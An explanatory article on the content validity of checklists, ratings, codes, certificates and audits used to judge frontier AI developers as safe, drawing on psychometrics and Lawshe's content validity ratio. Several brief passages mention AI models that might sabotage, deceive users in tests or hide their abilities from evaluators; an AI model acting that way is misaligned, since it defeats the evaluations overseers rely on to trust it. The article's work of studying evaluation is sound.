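# Content validity of expert-built checklists used to certify AI systems as safe

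## What does it mean for a safety checklist to cover safety?

Content validity is the degree to which the items on a test or checklist are relevant to what its authors want to measure and, taken together, cover all of it. The term comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, and test developers have argued over it since the 1950s. It now also applies to AI, where companies, auditors, governments and campaign groups judge advanced models and their developers against lists of items that experts wrote or picked. One item might be whether a developer checks its models for the ability to help with biological weapons. Another might be whether employees can report a safety problem without losing their jobs. A model or firm that satisfies enough items passes or gets a good grade, and the public takes the grade as a measure of safety.

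Readers tend to take a checklist grade to mean that experts endorsed the items, that the items cover safety, and that whatever passes is safer than whatever fails. Content validity concerns the second claim, which can easily be false even when the other two are true. A panel can approve every item on a list that omits a major part of safety, and that list can still pick out the safer firms if careful firms happen to do well on the items it includes.

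### A driving test without any driving

A country might license drivers on a written exam alone. The licensing office wants to measure the ability to drive safely, but it can't observe that ability directly, so it has to infer it from things it can observe. Psychometricians call an attribute like this a construct. The construct's domain is everything that belongs to it, which here includes knowing what the signs mean as well as braking in time, judging gaps in traffic, and noticing cyclists. Each exam question is an item. A checklist is any fixed list of items, including audit criteria and the indicators behind a published rating.

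Content validity requires a test's items to be both relevant to what it measures and comprehensive. A written driving exam can be relevant, since knowing what a stop sign means is part of driving safely, but it is far from comprehensive because it never tests candidates behind the wheel. *Content Validity in Psychological Assessment* (Haynes, Richard and Kubany, 1995) sets a slightly stricter standard than comprehensiveness by requiring items to be proportional to the parts of the construct. Its example is a questionnaire on panic attacks with three items about the fear of dying and only one about heart symptoms. Both topics appear, but the fear of dying has more weight in the total score. A safety rating with forty items on published documents and one on protecting the model from theft would have the same fault.

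Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two ways an assessment can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means that the assessment misses an important part of the construct, as a driving test would if it consisted only of a written exam. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. A capable driver who reads slowly will do badly on a wordy exam (irrelevant difficulty), and a poor driver who already knows the questions will do well (irrelevant easiness). Both could plausibly affect an AI rating. A firm with a large policy department can produce a document for every item, while a smaller firm with identical practices may lose marks because it never wrote those practices down. Messick thought that underrepresentation and irrelevant variance were both present in all assessments. He also extended the principles of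 validity from people to objects and institutions, so they apply to AI models and their developers.

Deciding what counts as irrelevant is hard because it depends on how broadly the quality being tested is defined. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which distorts scores on a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader quality that American mathematics teachers called "mathematical power". Similarly, good documentation is part of AI safety if safety includes letting outsiders check a developer's work, but it is irrelevant if safety means only a low chance of harm. A panel has to settle on a definition of safety before it can rate checklist items.

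The panel that writes a checklist also has to decide what the domain includes. For a job or a school subject, test developers can watch people do the work or read the curriculum, but even then complete specifications are rare. Linn (1980), in *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures*, found that arithmetic computation was still the main example of a domain whose possible items could, in principle, all be listed, and noted that some people thought the task hopeless for anything less trivial. Safety in advanced AI is much harder to specify than arithmetic. There is no agreed inventory to sample from, so the panel judges its checklist's coverage against a boundary it drew itself.

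### Approval, consistency and prediction

Three other properties are often mistaken for coverage. Face validity means that the test looks reasonable to an observer. Reliability means that the same candidate would get roughly the same mark on another day or from another examiner. Criterion validity means that scores track an outcome measured separately, such as crashes in the five years after the exam. A machine-marked theory exam could be extremely reliable and look respectable without including any driving.

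Haynes and colleagues show how a measure can perform well statistically and still have poor content validity. Their example is a system for observing how married couples communicate that leaves out tone of voice and similar signals. Observers using it might agree closely, its parts might correlate well, and its scores might even predict which couples stay married, but it would still omit part of marital communication. They add that a test with poor content can correlate strongly with an outcome because of something outside the construct. For instance, marks on a driving theory test might predict crashes because cautious people study more.

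Expert approval is the usual evidence for content validity, and the strength of that evidence depends heavily on what the experts were asked. *Ensuring content validity of psychological and educational tests* (Beck, 2020) reviewed 72 reports on test development, 56 of which gave some information about using experts. It counted 113 requests to experts. Of these, 41 concerned how items related to the subject matter, 33 concerned wording, only five concerned whether the items were representative, and two concerned the definition of the content area. The reports were a convenience sample from German research programmes and two American journals, so the exact proportions should not carry much weight. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that an expert-reviewed safety checklist is complete, since a panel could approve the wording of every item without anyone mentioning that a major hazard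 is missing.

Many panels use a Delphi study. Experts rate or comment on the items separately and anonymously, the organisers show them the group's answers, and the experts answer again, usually until agreement reaches a certain level or the planned rounds run out. The result records what the panel agreed on, given the items and questions it was shown.

### From the word "safety" to a score

A checklist can lose part of the concept it is meant to measure at several points between the idea and the final score. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, describes four levels in this process, adapted from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. The first is the background concept, the broad and loosely defined set of meanings that people attach to a word. Researchers narrow this into a systematised concept, an explicit definition that ties the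 word to observable things, along with a rule for combining the observations. From that they build measurement instruments, such as scoring rules and instructions for human raters, which they apply to produce the measurements.

The running example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demean". A team might systematise it by choosing women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, listing linguistic patterns such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and deciding to count how often those patterns occur. The instrument is then a set of annotators with guidelines, and the measurement is a count for each output of the AI system.

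For a safety checklist, the background concept is everything anyone means by "safe", from polite answers to the prevention of catastrophe. The systematised concept would be a single definition specifying which of these meanings count, which observable facts are relevant to them and how to combine those facts. The instrument is the items as worded, the scoring guide and the assessors. The measurement is the firm's score of 61 out of 100.

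Content validity can fail at either of the first two steps. The definition may leave out important parts of the background concept, or the instrument may fail to match the definition. Wallach and colleagues divide the question into three facets:

- **Contestedness** is disagreement over what the concept means, or over how to put it into practice.
- **Substantive validity** is the match between the definition and the observable phenomena that belong to the concept, all of them and only them. At the next step down, it is the match between the instrument and the definitions of the things it counts.
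- **Structural validity** is whether the rule for combining the parts fits the way the parts really relate to the concept, and whether the instrument follows that rule.

Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and concluded that trustworthiness is a contested concept, shaped by those with the power to define it. They also note that the wider literature uses the word both for a property of the system and for how the system appears to the person deciding whether to trust it. A checklist could cover one of these meanings thoroughly and miss the other.

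Substantive validity is another term for relevance and comprehensiveness, and Wallach and colleagues show how outsiders can find a gap. Members of the relevant social groups might point out that a list of demeaning patterns omits calling people with disabilities "inspirational", an omission the team encountered in its own work. Those best placed to notice such gaps may not have technical credentials.

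Structural validity gets less attention than it should because adding up points seems natural. Messick noted that a simple total lets good performance on some algebra skills make up for poor performance on others, and that nobody had checked whether this suited the decision at hand. It plainly does not suit a driving test, where a candidate who parks well but runs a red light should fail, and many practical tests have a rule to that effect. Similarly, a safety rating that sums its items lets excellent documentation offset a lack of safeguards on the model. The total can therefore misrepresent the system's safety even if every item is relevant and the set is complete.

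Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, whose definitions of a stereotype were so general that crowdworkers had to rely on their own. Some might count a factually true generalisation as a stereotype and others might not. Expert panels can have the same problem. Experts who are given forty items and the word "safety" but no definition must each supply one, and they can agree on all forty items while meaning different things by "safety".

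### Items that make up safety

Psychologists commonly check whether items belong together by seeing whether they correlate. This makes sense for a personality or anxiety scale. The *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures*, from a project that sets standards for health questionnaires, treats anxiety as something that shows up in worrying thoughts and other signs. The anxiety produces the answers, so they should rise and fall together. A model like this, in which the items are symptoms of what is being measured, is called reflective.

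Stress can instead be measured with a formative model, in which the items together make up the thing being measured. An earlier paper from the same project, *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, describes a stress questionnaire with items on job loss, divorce and a death in the family. There is no reason to expect someone who has lost a job to have lost a relative as well. The Delphi panel behind the COSMIN standards agreed that internal consistency statistics, which summarise how closely the items correlate, have a clear meaning only for reflective items that all measure one thing.

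Most items on a developer's safety checklist look formative. Securing the model against theft, testing it for dangerous capabilities and having a plan for incidents are parts of being safe, and a firm can do one without the others. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008) say that researchers need a census of such parts, and they quote Bollen and Lennox's reason: "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct". A questionnaire about symptoms, such as worrying, needs only a decent sample of questions, because one more question about worrying changes little.

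A small calculation shows how badly internal consistency can mislead here. In its standardised form, the most common statistic, Cronbach's alpha, is

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Suppose a checklist has ten items about documentation, each pair correlating at 0.5. Alpha is 0.91, which most researchers would consider excellent. Now add two items on security that correlate with nothing else on the list, or with each other. The average correlation drops to 0.34 and alpha falls to 0.86. The list has gained a part of safety that it lacked, and the statistic has got worse. Someone trimming the list to improve alpha would delete the security items first. Nothing in the formula refers to items that nobody wrote.

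Some items for AI models are closer to symptoms. If a model deceives users in ten different test scenarios, one underlying tendency may explain all ten, and dropping one would barely reduce coverage. Formative items are also controversial in psychometrics. *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) defends a version in which the items cause the construct, and concedes that this runs against the predominant view. But the controversy does not make alpha a test of coverage, because a reflective scale can also have a high alpha while missing a facet.

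### Is content validity a kind of validity?

Some prominent psychometricians have thought that the term "content validity" should be dropped. Linn quotes Messick's 1975 advice to call it content relevance or content representativeness, "but don't call it content validity". The objection is that validity concerns what one may conclude from scores, and a panel that reviews items has seen no scores. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* recounts that Messick repeated the point in 1989, arguing that evidence about content bears on a test's relevance and representativeness but does not directly support inferences from its results. In *Validity* (1987), Messick recognized only one type of validity, construct validity, which needed several lines of evidence.

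In 1977, in a passage that Linn quotes, the industrial psychologist Robert Guion wrote that people had reached judgments of content validity "too swiftly, glibly, and easily", and had accepted tests on that basis that would otherwise have been unacceptable. He kept the idea but proposed minimum conditions for accepting a measure on its content: the domain involves behaviour with a generally accepted meaning, its definition is unambiguous, it is relevant to the purpose, qualified judges agree that the measure samples it adequately, and the measure is reliable. Linn replied that meaning and relevance already require evidence beyond content. An AI safety checklist would have difficulty meeting the first of Guion's conditions, because people dispute what "safe" means.

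In *The Meaning of Content Validity*, Fitzpatrick (1983) found that specialists used "content validity" for six different things, including the sampling of items, the sampling of responses and the technical quality of the questions. She concluded that each already had a better name and that test specialists should drop the term.

Stephen Sireci gave the main defence of content validity. In 1998 he described it as four elements of test quality: the definition of the domain, how well the test represents it, the relevance of the items, and the soundness of the process that produced the test. In *Validity evidence based on test content* (2014), Sireci and Faulkner-Bond see the logic in Messick's objection but call the dispute one of terminology. They argue that practitioners and lay readers understand the term "content validity" and that it describes something every test needs.

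They are probably right that the word matters little. But Guion's worry remains whatever word is used, because "validated by experts" suggests that the experts judged the scores when they have only seen the items. Linn's position is the most useful one for AI checklists. He held that evidence about content is necessary but rarely, if ever, sufficient. He pointed out that even a perfect random sample from a perfectly defined domain shows only that someone who answered a given share of the items correctly would answer about the same share of the whole domain correctly under the same conditions. Concluding that the person is incompetent takes further evidence, as does moving from "this firm met 80 per cent of the criteria" to "this firm is safe".

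Both camps also accept that a test's validity depends on how its scores are used. Shepard (2016) quotes the joint standards of the three main American testing and psychology associations, which define validity as how well evidence and theory support interpreting scores for a proposed use. Haynes and colleagues apply this to content. The items in a depression questionnaire may be adequate for a quick screening but inadequate for planning treatment. Similarly, a checklist that helps a hospital rule out careless chatbot suppliers may cover far too little for a regulator deciding whether a new model can go on sale.

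The match between items and construct also weakens over time. Haynes and colleagues observe that unchanged 1960s systems for coding marital communication had lost content validity by the 1990s, because later research showed that signals they omitted were important. AI checklists lose content validity faster, since the models change as well as the theories about them. A checklist written when models only answered questions would have no items on what a model does when it can run commands on a company's computers.

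## Which checklists and audits are applied to advanced AI models, and what do their results claim?

Most instruments applied to advanced AI assess a company or a document, and only a few of their items concern how a model behaves. Their results take different forms, which are easy to confuse. A certificate is a certifying body's statement that something meets a published standard. A rating is a grade from an outside group, based mostly on public evidence and given with or without the company's consent. An audit examines the company more closely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. Legal compliance means that a company has done what a statute requires,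 which regulators and courts ultimately decide.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest of the ratings, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The fourth edition, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Ten indicators cover information sharing, nine cover current harms and six cover risk assessment. Safety frameworks, governance and "existential safety" (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities) have four each.

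The Institute selected the indicators, keeping 35 from the previous edition and adding two, on major safety incidents and on military use. It says that the domains echo the EU's Code of Practice and the G7's voluntary reporting scheme, and that it highlights existential safety because the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. Several indicators come from other groups. The four on safety frameworks follow a set developed by SaferAI, a research nonprofit, and four of the nine on current harms are existing benchmarks, standard tests that researchers run on a model. These benchmarks are among the few indicators that measure a model directly.

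The items vary widely in how directly they relate to danger. Companies get credit for human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm, and also for filling in the Institute's own survey. The survey item is relevant only under the broader definition of safety, which includes openness to outsiders.

The evidence runs to 3 June 2026 and consists mainly of what companies have published, plus news reports, benchmark results and the survey, which five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside reviewers read it, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. Each reviewer gave letter grades for whole domains within their own expertise and decided how much each indicator should count, so in practice the 37 indicators serve more to organise the evidence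 than as separately scored items. The Institute then averaged the grades.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
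| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Scores use the American grade scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. OpenAI's overall score is 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the Index lists its grade as a C in the tables but a C+ in the text. The three leading companies did best on information sharing and worst on existential safety, where reviewers found that even they had "no explicit safety strategy". Nobody ran human uplift trials on the flagship models in the Index, and almost no company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

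The Future of Life Institute presents the grades as a measure of how responsibly companies develop and deploy AI. It also says that the strongest performers remain far from adequate, that it cannot independently verify what companies report, and that the indicators do not cover every dimension of safety. Anthropic's C+ means that a panel relying mostly on public evidence judged its practices middling, but better than those of its competitors. The grade reflects the company's conduct and falls well short of showing that its models are "the safest".

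### SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks

SaferAI's own assessment is much narrower and covers only frontier safety frameworks, the policies that developers publish on managing severe risks from their most capable models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after promising to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. They excluded other documents, partly because big companies publish more and would have had an advantage.

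They derived their 65 criteria from a single earlier paper by Campos and colleagues (2025), which adapted risk management from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four dimensions:

- risk identification, which includes looking for hazards that nobody has listed yet
- risk analysis and evaluation, which includes saying how much risk is acceptable
- risk treatment, meaning security, safeguards and monitoring
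- risk governance, meaning who decides and who checks them

Each criterion has a short checklist. For example, one criterion requires the company to state its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, for every type of risk. A company might express this as economic damage for cyberattacks and as a number of deaths for biological weapons. The scorers gave 0% if the framework never mentioned the subject and 100% if it met the highest possible standard, with fixed steps in between. Firm language such as "we will" earned more than discretionary language such as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the dimensions, a second scored governance, and two more checked everything for consistency. Scoring twelve companies on 65 criteria produced 780 scores.

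The overall score is a weighted average. If s is a company's score on a criterion and w is that criterion's weight, with the weights adding up to one, then

overall score = sum of (w × s) over all criteria

The four dimensions count equally, and the team set the weights within each one by its own view of what matters most. Anthropic had the highest overall score, about 34%, which is the average of its 26, 21, 41 and 49% on the four dimensions. OpenAI followed with 33%, then the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is relevant to G42's third-place ranking.

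They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51% by replacing s in the formula with the best score any company achieved on each criterion. This is what a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on every point. It is almost three times the median, so a lack of workable examples cannot explain all of the low scores. The gap is widest in governance, with a ceiling of 75% and a median of 20%. On other points there was little to copy. For example, no company scored above 10% for having a process to identify new kinds of risk.

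Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an aspirational benchmark and say that low scores, such as Anthropic's 34%, may be natural in such a young field. More importantly, the scores don't measure how safe a company is, because they reflect whether its framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good. A company could score well for defining a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything. It could also break its commitments, as xAI did when it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results. Its framework had committed it to sharing those results.

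Stelling and colleagues say that moving from the median to the peer ceiling could substantially improve safety, provided that better frameworks go along with lower risk. The link between passing and being safer is an assumption here.

The percentages also apply only to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

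The Future of Life Institute took the safety-framework indicators in its Index from SaferAI, so that part of the Index and the whole SaferAI assessment rest on the same ideas about what a framework should contain. If Campos and colleagues overlooked something, both could easily have omitted it. The similarity between the two lists is therefore weak evidence that either is complete.

### An earlier rubric that asked for more judgment

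*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) had already proposed a way to grade the quality of these policies when only four companies had published one. It has seven criteria and 21 indicators. Two criteria concern effectiveness: credibility, which is how likely the framework would be to keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and robustness to surprises and failed safeguards. Three concern whether the company will follow it: feasibility, compliance, and whether the staff responsible have enough resources and independence. The last two, transparency and external scrutiny, affect how well outsiders can check the rest.

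Alaga and colleagues proposed grading a framework on each criterion from A ("gold standard") to F. The graders could be surveyed experts, a Delphi panel, or auditors with access to confidential information. They recommended against a single overall grade, because a framework that failed on credibility and robustness would deserve no praise even if it got an A on every other criterion.

The credibility criterion comes closer to measuring safety than anything in SaferAI's list, because it requires graders to judge whether the plan would work, but it gives them far fewer concrete things to check. One of its three indicators is whether relevant experts agree that the plan is credible. Alaga and colleagues consider this weaker than empirical evidence, partly because the experts might be biased. They also thought their criteria were probably not exhaustive. They illustrated the rubric with five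 hypothetical frameworks and did not grade any real ones, so there are no results to compare with SaferAI's.

### Legal compliance

Regulators have begun to rely on the same kind of document. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and following the Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. ActuIA's *AI Act* reports that thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with contributions from over 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, academics and civil society groups. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* reports that the EU's AI Board and the European Commission then approved it as meeting the Act's requirements. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and developers who sign it must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified risk-management criteria.

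The Code is voluntary, and developers may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The underlying duties are binding and took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, although for models already on the market the date is 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). A later EU law postponed the separate rules on "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027.

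Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to sign the Code in 2025. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. By signing, a developer promises to follow a process, and full compliance would mean that it had met its duties under the Act. Neither means that the Commission has found a model safe. xAI received an F in the Index despite signing the safety chapter.

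California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it, so each developer writes many of the items the state will judge it against. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing models without risk assessments it had committed to publishing. Even if the Midas Project is right, the models could be harmless, and publishing the missing documents late would not change how the models behave.

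Illinois enacted an AI safety law in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the audits become compulsory a year later, and only for frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. The auditor checks compliance with the act, which requires developers, among other things, to carry out the frameworks they wrote. A less demanding framework would therefore make the audit easier to pass.

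Legislators in one state have required audits, but other states are still setting up the auditing profession. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* lists two California measures from 2026, one to develop standards for auditors and one to create a public register of auditors, and a Virginia measure requiring a state commission to study licensing.

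### Certifying a management system

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification body to check whether its management system meets the requirements. The certificate covers that system within a stated scope and does not certify any model as safe.

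In the driving test analogy, this is like certifying that a driving school keeps proper records, trains its instructors and investigates complaints. These practices may well make its pupils better drivers, but the certifier has not watched any of them drive. A company that advertises "certified AI" because it holds ISO/IEC 42001 certification invites customers to conclude, wrongly, that the certifier tested the AI itself.

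### Audits and levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors look far beyond published policies and examine the company as a whole, with secure access to confidential material. An accurate audit of one product can still mislead, because the company may also run an internal model with fewer safeguards or protect its model files poorly against theft. The auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

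The proposal defines four AI assurance levels, or AALs, which state how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** takes weeks or a few months, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor, and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. A sample conclusion is that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks".
- **AAL-2** takes months and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors interview staff and repeat some of the company's own tests, and might confirm that it followed its release procedure for a particular model.
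- **AAL-3** is a commitment of several years with access to all the company's models and decisions. It should catch most concealment.
- **AAL-4** is continuous and should detect deliberate deception even by a well-funded company. The proposal compares it to the verification of arms control treaties.

Brundage and colleagues guess that the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year, but they stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They said that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. The closest examples were a few narrower reviews, such as a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might commit sabotage. They count that review among the first at AAL-1.

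The assurance levels describe how thoroughly an auditor examined a company, not how safe the company is. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The levels also don't measure content validity, which concerns what the auditor looked for. A company could undergo an extremely thorough audit against a standard that omits a major hazard, and they acknowledge that auditing needs a meaningful set of standards.

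In December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The same companies gave themselves until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, to adopt minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls.

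Companies also influence what auditors see and say. In November 2026, Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, joined an OpenAI pilot scheme that was meant to give outsiders a close look at its training process. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that within weeks Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. In October, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (Radar Digital, 2026) summarised a Reuters investigation into how both companies tried to control what independent auditors published. The companies said they were protecting confidential information. Some restrictions of that kind are reasonable, but readers of the final report need to know about them, because a clean result for one stage of training does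 not show whether the others are safe.

The table compares the main instruments. The last column gives the strongest conclusion that a good result can support if everyone involved does the job properly.

| Instrument | Form | Source of the items | Number of items | Who scores | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Rating of companies | Future of Life Institute, partly from SaferAI and existing benchmarks | 37 indicators | Seven outside reviewers | Reviewers consider the company's practices responsible |
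| SaferAI assessment | Rating of documents | SaferAI, from Campos and colleagues | 65 criteria | SaferAI researchers | The framework makes firm, detailed commitments |
| Grading rubric | Proposed rating of documents | Alaga and colleagues | 7 criteria, 21 indicators | Surveyed experts, a Delphi panel or auditors | The plan is credible and the company is likely to follow it |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Route to legal compliance | 13 independent experts, after consultation | Commitments, each with measures | EU AI Office | The developer meets its duties under the AI Act |
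| Illinois audit | Compliance audit | State law and the developer's own framework | Varies with the framework | Independent auditor | The developer did what the law and its framework required |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certificate | International standards committee | Requirements for a management system | Certification body | The organisation's management system meets the standard |
| AI assurance levels | Proposed scale for audits | Brundage and colleagues, drawing on other industries | Four levels, no fixed list of items | Independent auditors | The audit's conclusion, good or bad, deserves confidence |

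### "Safe" and "validated"

None of these instruments is designed to produce a finding that a frontier model is safe. The sample conclusions in *Frontier AI Auditing* are all narrower, and each is tied to a method, a period or a particular release. Some other scheme may have issued a certificate that uses the word "safe", but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a signature on the EU Code or a good grade in the Index would not justify the word. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar, long-standing misunderstanding in financial auditing, an "expectations gap" between the public, who think an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, and the auditors, who promise much less.

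There is also no sign that anyone has formally validated the items. The Future of Life Institute, SaferAI, and Alaga and colleagues all explain where their items came from, but none reports a content-validation study, in which judges rate the relevance of each item and look for missing ones. SaferAI has the best substitute, since it can trace its criteria to established practice in other industries and notes that many of the criteria include measures that had broad support in an earlier survey of AI experts. This is decent evidence that the items are relevant but much weaker evidence that they are comprehensive, because aviation and nuclear power never had to test a product that might hide its abilities.

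Accounts of how the EU Code was drafted describe expert authorship, wide consultation and official approval. Such wide consultation may well have exposed some gaps, but the AI Board's approval shows that the Code satisfies the AI Act, not that it covers safety. Similarly, standards bodies draft standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 in committee and adopt them by vote, which establishes that their members agreed on them.

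Brundage and colleagues came closest to checking coverage. They compared their four kinds of risk with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public log of harms and near misses. The only incidents that did not fit involved other sorts of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little damage. This is a sensible test, and the other lists would benefit from a similar one. But it used only past incidents and four very broad headings, so it could not have revealed a danger that no system has yet caused, or shown whether an auditor's detailed criteria under each heading are complete.

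## How do psychometricians test whether each item belongs?

To test an item, psychometricians give a panel of judges a definition of the construct, have each judge rate the item against it, and calculate how much the judges agree. This requires little more than ten willing experts and a spreadsheet.

The item "An outside body tested the model before release" would suit many AI checklists. To test whether it belongs, the team building the checklist first defines the domain, here the safety of a newly released model, and divides it into parts such as dangerous capabilities, safeguards and protection against theft. The team writes items for each part, usually more than it needs, because judges will reject some. It then recruits the judges, often five to ten, who work separately. They read the definition, rate every item and comment on the wording. The team turns the ratings into an index for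 each item and compares it with a cut-off.

Finally, the team drops or rewords the items that fall short. Judges should rate each reworded item, since it is in effect a new one. The outside-testing item would probably need rewording. It doesn't specify what the testers looked for, or whether a paying customer counts as an outside body, so two judges could approve it with different tests in mind.

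### Lawshe's content validity ratio

One of the earliest indices, and still one of the most widely used, comes from research on hiring tests. In 1975 the industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe had judges place each item in one of three categories: essential to doing the job, useful but not essential, or not necessary. His content validity ratio, or CVR, is

CVR = (n_e − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of judges and n_e is the number who call the item essential. The ratio is −1 if nobody does, 0 if exactly half do and +1 if everybody does. A vote for "useful but not essential" counts the same as a vote for "not necessary". If eight of ten experts call outside testing essential, the CVR is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.60.

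Whether 0.60 is enough depends on how easily it could arise by chance. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe’s content validity ratio*, calculated exact cut-offs by finding the smallest number of "essential" votes that a panel of judges tossing coins would reach no more than 5% of the time. The test is one-sided because only high agreement counts in an item's favour. Ten such judges can vote in 1,024 equally likely ways, and 56 of these (5.5%) contain eight or more "essential" votes, so the outside-testing item, with eight, narrowly fails. It needs nine, since nine or more would occur only 1.1% of the time.

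| Judges | "Essential" votes needed | Minimum CVR | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 3.1% |
| 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.6% |
| 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 7 | 0.75 | 3.5% |
| 9 | 8 | 0.78 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.80 | 1.1% |
| 12 | 10 | 0.67 | 1.9% |
| 13 | 10 | 0.54 | 4.6% |
| 14 | 11 | 0.57 | 2.9% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.50 | 2.1% |
| 30 | 20 | 0.33 | 4.9% |
| 40 | 26 | 0.30 | 4.0% |

With seven judges, only a unanimous vote passes, because judges voting by coin toss would give an item six or more votes 6.25% of the time. With four judges, no item can pass, because even a unanimous vote would occur by chance 6.25% of the time. The test becomes lenient on large panels. An item can pass with 26 votes out of 40, even though 14 experts did not think it essential. Passing shows that the panel's agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that the agreement is strong.

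The cut-offs also change unevenly with panel size. A panel of 12 needs ten votes and so does a panel of 13, so adding one judge makes it easier for an item to pass. Ayre and Scally note that this can help in choosing a panel size. It is also a reason to fix the size in advance, because a team that added a thirteenth judge after seeing the first twelve judges' ratings could get a failing item to pass.

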